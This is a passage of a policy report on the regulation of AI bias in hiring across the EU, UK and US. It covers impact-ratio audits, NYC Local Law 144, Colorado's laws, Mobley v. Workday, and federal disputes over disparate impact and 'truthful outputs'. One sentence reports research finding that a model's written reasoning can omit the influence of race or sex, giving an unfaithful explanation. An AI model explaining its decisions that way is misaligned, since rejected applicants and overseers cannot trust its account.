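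Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants volunteer their ethnicity, and the tool passes 30 of 120 minority applicants and 168 of 480 others. The pass rates are 25% and 35%, an impact ratio of 0.71. The ten-point gap has a margin of error of about nine points, so the employer has a reason to investigate but little idea how large the problem is. It also can't compare pass rates by ethnicity among the 400 who didn't answer.

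The ban on access by others stops the employer from sending the ethnicity records to the vendor, which could probably find the cause faster. The employer can still send the totals if the groups are large enough to hide individuals. It is less clear whether an outside auditor or a cloud storage company counts as an "other party", and a strict reading would push employers towards doing their own audits.

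Deleting the data causes a similar difficulty. The employer can keep the totals for comparison but has to collect new data to check the tool the following year. If someone later questions how the employer grouped the applicants, it may no longer be able to repeat the calculation.

The EU justified the wider exception by saying that deployers can also introduce bias, and that bias matters in systems outside the high-risk list, such as those that assess permit applications. The main objection is that more organisations will hold records that could expose people or help someone discriminate against them. According to the National Law Review, the data protection authorities wanted such processing to remain strictly necessary, clearly limited and well protected. The final text keeps the words "strictly necessary".

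For hiring, the case for Article 4a seems stronger, because nobody can measure disparate impact without group data. Its larger weakness is that it expressly creates no duty for deployers to look for bias. An employer that tests and finds an impact ratio of 0.71 has created evidence that a rejected applicant could use in court, so employers that expect to find bias have the least reason to test.

### Standards and thresholds

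The Act sets no maximum gap between groups and no minimum impact ratio. Providers choose their own thresholds under Article 9, so a tool with an impact ratio of 0.8 would fail at a vendor that requires at least 0.9 and pass at one that accepts 0.7. China's 90% pass mark is a poor test of discrimination, but an inspector can check whether a provider has met it.

Technical standards are supposed to make the European duties more precise. Once the EU has officially recognised a standard, the law presumes that a provider which follows it complies with the duties it covers. A joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is writing these standards, including one on managing bias, prEN 18283. Davenport (2025), the head of one of the committee's working groups, presented the data rules in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. When the EU amended the Act in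 July 2026, it still described the standards as delayed.

A standard might not set a numerical limit either, because the right limit depends on the job, the sample size and whether the employer can justify the gap between groups. A standard could still be very useful if it required providers to test the finished product, report results for each group with margins of error, and explain their threshold before they see the results.

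### General-purpose models

Companies such as OpenAI and Google have some duties regardless of how customers use their models. Article 53 of the AI Act requires technical documentation, which must describe the training data and, where applicable, the methods for detecting identifiable biases in it. The provider must give this documentation to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, on request. It must also inform companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations. None of these duties requires the provider to reduce bias, so it could comply by accurately documenting a biased model.

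Article 55 also requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, which can include widespread harm to fundamental rights. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how. Discrimination is not among the four risks that its signatories must always assess, which are loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

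Signatories must also consider other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so a provider could decide that discrimination qualifies. It would then have to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking that risk, as set out in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). But the provider has wide discretion to decide otherwise, since a chatbot writing slightly weaker reference letters for women has little in common with the four listed risks. The European Union describes such codes as having limited legal effect, and following one does not create a presumption that the provider complies with the Act.

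### What other laws cover

European equality law already applies to employers that use AI. It forbids direct discrimination, which is close to disparate treatment, and indirect discrimination, which is close to disparate impact. In employment it covers sex, ethnicity, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. An employer can't defend itself by saying the software made the decision. Like the AI Act, equality law sets no general numerical threshold, so courts judge whether a group is at a particular disadvantage and whether the employer has a good enough justification.

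Equality law mostly depends on someone bringing a case. If a job applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none, but a rejected applicant rarely has such facts. The amended AI Act should help. Under Article 77, public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documents about an AI system through its supervisory authority, which can request them from the provider or deployer.

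The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people some protection against fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that even producing a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it, and the same reasoning could apply to scores for job applicants. The regulation also requires an impact assessment when processing personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. This requirement could partly cover the private employers that Article 27 of the AI Act leaves out.

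European law is weakest on harmful portrayal. If a chatbot gave women worse service than men, equality law might apply, because the EU bans sex and ethnic discrimination in many services as well as at work. But a picture generator that shows nearly every doctor as a man denies no particular person a job or a service, and it is not on the AI Act's high-risk list.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026 by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes the existing law as patchy and confused, with many regulators but none that coordinates the others. The committee objects that large developers can pass liability to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are less able to spot risks. It wants an AI bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses and strong penalties.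 It also argues that responsibility should sit with whoever is best able to prevent harm. This principle would put more of the work on model providers than EU law does, though employers using hiring tools would still have to compare results for their own applicants, since only they can do so. The government had two months to respond.

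## What law in the United States requires

The United States has no national law on AI bias. Employers and vendors face a mix of city and state rules, along with civil rights laws written decades before generative AI. New York City requires employers to publish a comparison between groups, which European law mostly leaves optional. The federal government disputes whether an unintended gap between groups should count as discrimination.

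### New York City's annual audit

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people in the city. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), such a tool is any computational process that is derived from machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics and produces a simple result, such as a score or recommendation, that substantially assists or replaces human judgement.

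A language model that scores CVs from 1 to 100 can meet this definition, but one that writes a paragraph about each applicant may not, even if recruiters follow the paragraph as closely as they would a score.

DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* sets out the main duties. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post the results publicly, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them. Fines start at $500 for a first violation and can reach $1,500 for each later one.

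The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations such as Hispanic women:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the group selected most often

If a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 20% and 15%, and women's impact ratio is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. Once the employer publishes that figure, it has met the audit duty. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could keep using the tool even at a ratio of 0.30. But a rejected applicant could use the published figure as evidence in a case under another law.

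The audit does not have to cover age or disability. A tool that rejected every applicant over 50 could get a perfect result.

### What the impact ratio can hide

Employers often judge impact ratios by the four-fifths guideline, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, which the employer may then have to justify. A court can still find discrimination when the ratio is above 0.8, or find none when it is below.

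The ratio does not depend on sample size. If the tool in the example had selected 20 of 100 men and 15 of 100 women, the ratio would still be 0.75, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. With 1,000 of each, selected at the same rates, chance would produce such a gap only about three times in a thousand.

A tool can also pass the four-fifths guideline when the gap between groups is statistically clear. In the hiring test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. Suppose a tool with the same gap called back 60% of applicants with White-sounding names and 57.88% of the others. Its impact ratio would be about 0.96, well above the four-fifths threshold. With 24,024 applicants in each group, as in that test, chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the gap, and the second group would receive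 about 500 fewer callbacks.

The same gap looks much worse when the employer is more selective:

| Callback rate, White-sounding names | Callback rate, Black-sounding names | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.88% | 0.96 |
| 20% | 17.88% | 0.89 |
| 10% | 7.88% | 0.79 |
| 5% | 2.88% | 0.58 |

A published audit should therefore give the number of applicants, the selection rates and a margin of error next to each ratio.

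When a tool only gives scores, the city's rules require auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, the ratio of the two shares is 1, even if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants and 15 of them are men. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which could exclude Native American applicants from many audits.

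### Few published audits and weak enforcement

Very few employers seem to publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found audit results from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. Some of the others may not have used a tool the law covers. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and outsiders can't tell which ones are ignoring it.

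This lets employers avoid coverage by saying that a recruiter makes the real decision and the score is only one of several factors. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, however, people who made the final decision largely followed biased advice. An employer that expects a bad result has the most to gain from deciding that its tool is not covered.

New York City has done little to check compliance with its AI hiring law. New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to RiskTemplate, his staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective".

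According to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Enforcement matters most in these cases, and applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about. The department has agreed to adopt most of the 13 recommendations, so enforcement may improve.

Even full compliance would not catch changes to the model between annual audits.

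### Colorado's two laws

Colorado came closest to a European-style law. Its AI Act of May 2024 covered developers and deployers of systems used in important decisions such as hiring, lending and admissions. *A Deep Dive into Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, describes a general duty of care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which the law defined to include differential treatment and differential impact. Companies also had to assess each system's effects, disclose its use and run a documented programme to manage the risks.

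"Reasonable care" is a flexible standard. It doesn't require a model to be free of bias, but an employer that never compared pass rates would have a hard time showing that it took reasonable care. Unlike New York's law, Colorado's also put duties on the developer, who can change the model.

The law never took effect. Colorado postponed it from February to 30 June 2026, and on 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it. The online tracker *AI State Legislation* reports that the US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. The department argued that two parts of the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection: its rule on disparate impact, which would force companies to adjust results by demographic group, and its exemptions for diversity programmes, which allowed discrimination. The tracker also reports that the court suspended enforcement.

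Colorado then replaced the law with one whose main duties are notice and explanation. The state House passed the new bill by 57 votes to 6 on 9 May, and it became law on 14 May. It requires companies to disclose their use of automated decision-making and gives consumers certain rights from 1 January 2027, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*.

Notice is useful because people can't challenge a tool they don't know about. Explanations are much less useful for finding bias. Suppose a company truthfully tells a woman that the tool rejected her because of a two-year career break. She still doesn't know that the same rule rejected 40% of women and 10% of men. Karvonen and Marks found that a model's written reasoning can leave out the influence of race or sex, so the explanation may also be wrong.

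Colorado's ordinary anti-discrimination laws still apply to employers. The state has dropped the specific duty of care, which would have given companies a reason to look for discrimination before anyone complained.

### California, Illinois and Texas

California and Illinois regulate AI in employment through their existing civil rights laws. California's amended rules, in force since October 2025, cover automated systems that help make employment decisions. According to Cooley's *How Employers Should Reshape AI Use As Laws Evolve* (2025), the rules require records to be kept for four years, and a vendor can be liable as the employer's agent.

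California does not require a bias audit, but anti-bias testing is now central evidence in discrimination cases there, according to Manatt's *AI-Assisted Hiring Faces a New Compliance Landscape in 2026*. A court can consider how good and how recent the testing was, what it found and how the employer responded. An audit of a model that the vendor has since replaced would therefore be weak evidence. A lack of testing can also count against an employer, which reduces the incentive to avoid looking for bias. The EU's Article 4a does not offset that incentive in a similar way.

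Illinois has gone further since January 2026. State of AI's *The AI Regulatory Preparation Roadmap* says that employers must tell workers and applicants when they use AI in employment decisions, and may not use AI that produces discriminatory outcomes. Employers are responsible even if a vendor supplied the tool, and the people affected can sue. The law also bans using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group, though this covers only one of many proxies.

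Texas took nearly the opposite approach. Its law, also in force since January 2026, prohibits using AI with the intent to discriminate. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, and only after giving the company a chance to correct the violation.

| Place | Main requirement for an employer | Does an unintended gap between groups matter? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Annual audit, publication and notice | The employer must publish it, but there is no limit |
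| California | Four years of records, with testing as evidence | Yes, unless the employer can justify it |
| Illinois | Notice, and no discriminatory effect | Yes |
| Texas | No intent to discriminate | Not by itself |

The difference between Texas's intent standard and Illinois's effects standard matters for language models because much of their bias is unintended. If an employer bought a screener without knowing that it marked applicants down for their dialect, Texas would struggle to prove intent. In Illinois, a rejected applicant could point to the discriminatory result, but would first have to discover it. Illinois requires notice of the tool but no published comparison between groups, so its rule would work better with an audit like New York's.

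### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American court case is about whether applicants can sue the company that supplies a hiring tool. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. He said its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). He had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system without success. Workday denies that its tools discriminate.

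Federal employment discrimination law mainly covers employers, employment agencies and unions, and Workday argued that it was none of these. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated part of the job of rejecting applicants to it. In May 2025, she allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

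In the latest rulings, in June 2026, Lin again refused to dismiss discrimination claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). She also let claims under California's civil rights law proceed, citing Workday's headquarters in the state (Morgan, 2026, *Lin lets California FEHA claims proceed in Workday Lawsuit*). Workday had argued that California's law did not apply. At a hearing, the judge called that position "odd" because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of all 50 states and other countries (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

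These rulings decide only that the plaintiffs may try to prove that Workday's tools are biased, not whether the tools are. But a case against a vendor could reveal whether a shared screener rejects the same people at every employer, which audits of individual employers miss. The vendor is the only company likely to hold the records that would show this.

Liability could also shift some testing from deployers to providers. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* notes that the case may extend liability beyond the employer. The effect is less clear for a company such as OpenAI, which supplies a general model to a hiring vendor. Such a company is one step further from the hiring decision, so it would be harder to call it the employer's agent.

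### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that it also covers disparate impact. Duke Power had required a high school diploma or an intelligence test for certain jobs, even though neither was significantly related to performance in those jobs, and both excluded more Black applicants. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991.

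A disparate impact claim has three steps. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with "business necessity". If the employer shows this, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

The Trump administration has been withdrawing federal support for disparate-impact claims since 2025. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 rejected much of the doctrine behind them. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, stopped handling these claims on 30 September 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. The EEOC has also removed its guidance on AI hiring tools from its website,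 National Law Review reports.

On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's legal advisers declared the EEOC's approach unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) would keep the three steps but make each much harder for applicants:

| Step | What Title VII says | How the opinion reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A particular practice causes the impact | The applicant must prove that this practice, rather than outside factors, caused the gap |
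| Justification | The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | It need only be a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose, and requirements such as aptitude tests are presumed job-related |
| Alternative | The employer refuses a less harmful alternative | The alternative must work equally well and add no cost or burden |

Under the opinion's reading, an employer could probably defend the rule against career breaks by saying that recent experience is helpful. An applicant would then have to prove that an alternative, such as a short skills test, would work as well and cost no more.

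The opinion's best argument is that disparate-impact law can push employers into deliberate discrimination. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results for fear of a disparate-impact claim. The firefighters who had passed lost their chance of promotion because of race.

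An employer with a biased screener could make the same mistake. In the example with an impact ratio of 0.75, selecting ten more women would raise the ratio to exactly 0.8. If the employer got there by adding points to women's scores, it would be treating men differently because of their sex. Employers will be more tempted to do this the more firmly officials treat 0.8 as a safe harbour.

The best argument for applying disparate impact law to AI is that software has no intent. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups, argues in *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) that disparate impact lets people challenge an unfair system without proving what its creators intended, and gives developers a reason to test for bias and correct it. If a hiring model learned from web text to mark down a dialect, neither the developer nor the employer may have wanted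 that result, so a law that covers only intentional discrimination could leave nobody responsible.

I find the federal argument convincing against using an impact ratio as a target, but not against using it as a reason to investigate. The employer in the example can find the rule that causes the gap and drop it if it does nothing useful, without adding points to anyone's score. The opinion accepts statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination, but this concession helps least with AI, where a large gap may be very weak evidence of what anyone intended.

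Paired tests are less affected by the dispute because they look for different treatment, which both sides condemn whichever group benefits. Most of the later models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured Black-sounding names, so an employer that ignored the result could also face action from federal officials. The Justice Department still pursues such cases. In February 2026 it settled with a company whose AI-generated job adverts had excluded US workers.

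The opinion guides federal agencies but does not change the statute. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that private and state-law claims remain. The opinion expressly does not address age discrimination, which includes the age claim in *Mobley*. But applicants will have to bring federal disparate-impact cases without the EEOC's help, and few people can afford the statistical experts these cases need.

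The 1978 federal guidelines for measuring disparate impact may also be rescinded. They were still in effect in June 2026, but by October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, apparently the same ones, for review. Rescinding them would remove the federal basis of the four-fifths guideline. Some of it may survive in state law, because four states have recently written disparate impact, the guidelines or both into their statutes.

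In December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop collecting employers' figures on the race and sex of their workers (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). The commission had used the figures for six decades to look for signs of discrimination. New York City may have to define its own race and sex categories for Local Law 144, which takes them from the federal report used to collect these figures.

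### A different meaning of bias

Federal rules for buying AI use "bias" in another sense. In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies in memorandum M-26-04 to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that the developer should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into the model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

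The memorandum puts the principles into effect through contracts. Vendors must give agencies basic documents about the model, its acceptable uses and how users can report problems. An agency that needs more detail can ask how the vendor trained the model and tests it for political bias, and what the system prompts do. A vendor that breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract.

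Some evidence supports the concern behind the memorandum. The executive order it implements cites image generators that changed the race of historical figures, as Gemini did in 2024. Elbouanani and colleagues found that models responded more favourably to left-wing politicians than to right-wing ones. Auditors can detect this kind of bias with paired tests, for example by asking a model to defend the same policy under each party's name and comparing the answers.

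But neutrality needs a reference point, just as fairness does. If one party's claims about a subject are less accurate than the other's, treating the two parties equally conflicts with truth-seeking. A model could also pass a test of political neutrality and still give lower scores to CVs with Black-sounding names, because the test does not measure racial bias. The memorandum covers only models that federal agencies buy, although a vendor may find it cheaper to sell the same model to everyone.

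### Do anti-discrimination duties make models less truthful?

The federal government has extended the argument about truth to state law. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to "the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in Moriarty, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, 2026). The order singled out Colorado's original law, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026).

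The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, published on 1 July 2026, argues that consumers expect AI companies to aim for truthful and accurate output. A company that secretly steers its model towards some other aim may therefore deceive them, even if it does so to comply with a state law. The statement names Colorado's revised law as an example.

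This argument is strongest for a chatbot that people rely on for facts. If a user asks how many American nurses are men and the model raises the number to avoid a stereotype, the answer is false and the user cannot tell why. The user would have good reason to feel deceived, whatever the company's motive.

Twenty-one attorneys general, led by the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), urged the FTC to drop the statement. They argue that models have no neutral output to protect, because developers shape a model at every stage, from choosing its data to training it on human preferences. The digital rights group EFF (2026) commented separately that nobody can complete post-training without making choices. The attorneys general add that consumers expect products to comply with the law, and that the FTC never explains how preventing discrimination makes a model less accurate.

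Correcting a hiring screener for bias can make it more or less accurate, depending on the correction. If more women than men hold a licence that the job requires, forcing equal pass rates would introduce errors. To that extent the FTC has a point. But disparate-impact law doesn't require equal rates here, because the employer can easily justify requiring the licence. If the screener also marks down licensed women because of their names, correcting that bias makes the screener more accurate.

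The FTC's argument is weak when applied to the many outputs that are neither true nor false. A score of 71 out of 100 for a job applicant is a judgement about what the employer should value, and so is the choice between "warm" and "capable" in a reference letter.

Disclosure could resolve part of the conflict. The FTC accepts that a company may avoid deceiving people by truthfully describing its model's aims. M-26-04 similarly allows judgements that users can readily see. A hiring vendor could state publicly that it trains its tool to ignore names and tests the results by sex and race. Employers would then know what they were buying, and the vendor would have no reason to leave the bias in place.

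The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to Colorado's revised law on free speech grounds. It argues that developers make editorial decisions about how a model answers, so the government can't force them to change or add to its output. This is a serious objection to any law against stereotyped stories or pictures, and it helps explain why American law does so little about harmful portrayal. The objection seems weaker against a law covering scores used to decide who gets an interview, because an employer that rejects women for their sex can't avoid liability by calling the rejection an opinion.

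In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general defended disparate-impact law more generally. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* calls it a longstanding and constitutional way to remove unjustified barriers and uncover disguised discrimination. It also says that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite laws passed by Congress. This argument is strong on who has the power to change the law but weaker on the problem in *Ricci*, because an employer that fears a lawsuit may still resort to the crude remedy of adjusting results by race.

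### Can the federal government override state rules?

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. The attorneys general say that only Congress can decide to do this, that courts interpret what Congress decided, and that the FTC has no such authority. The FTC concedes that the act it enforces does not expressly pre-empt state law. It would have to persuade a court that a company could not obey both laws, which would be difficult if the company could do so by disclosing what its model does.

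A statute from Congress would be a much greater threat to state rules. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would block some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes these as laws related to AI development. Epstein Becker Green says the draft preserves states' authority over AI in employment, so the California and Illinois rules would probably survive.

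In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI quickly but preserve state oversight, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has contested every federal attempt to pre-empt state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

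Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms and take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the mix of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard has become possible. If that standard covered discrimination, Congress would have to decide whether unintended gaps between groups count as discrimination. A bill that counted them would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.
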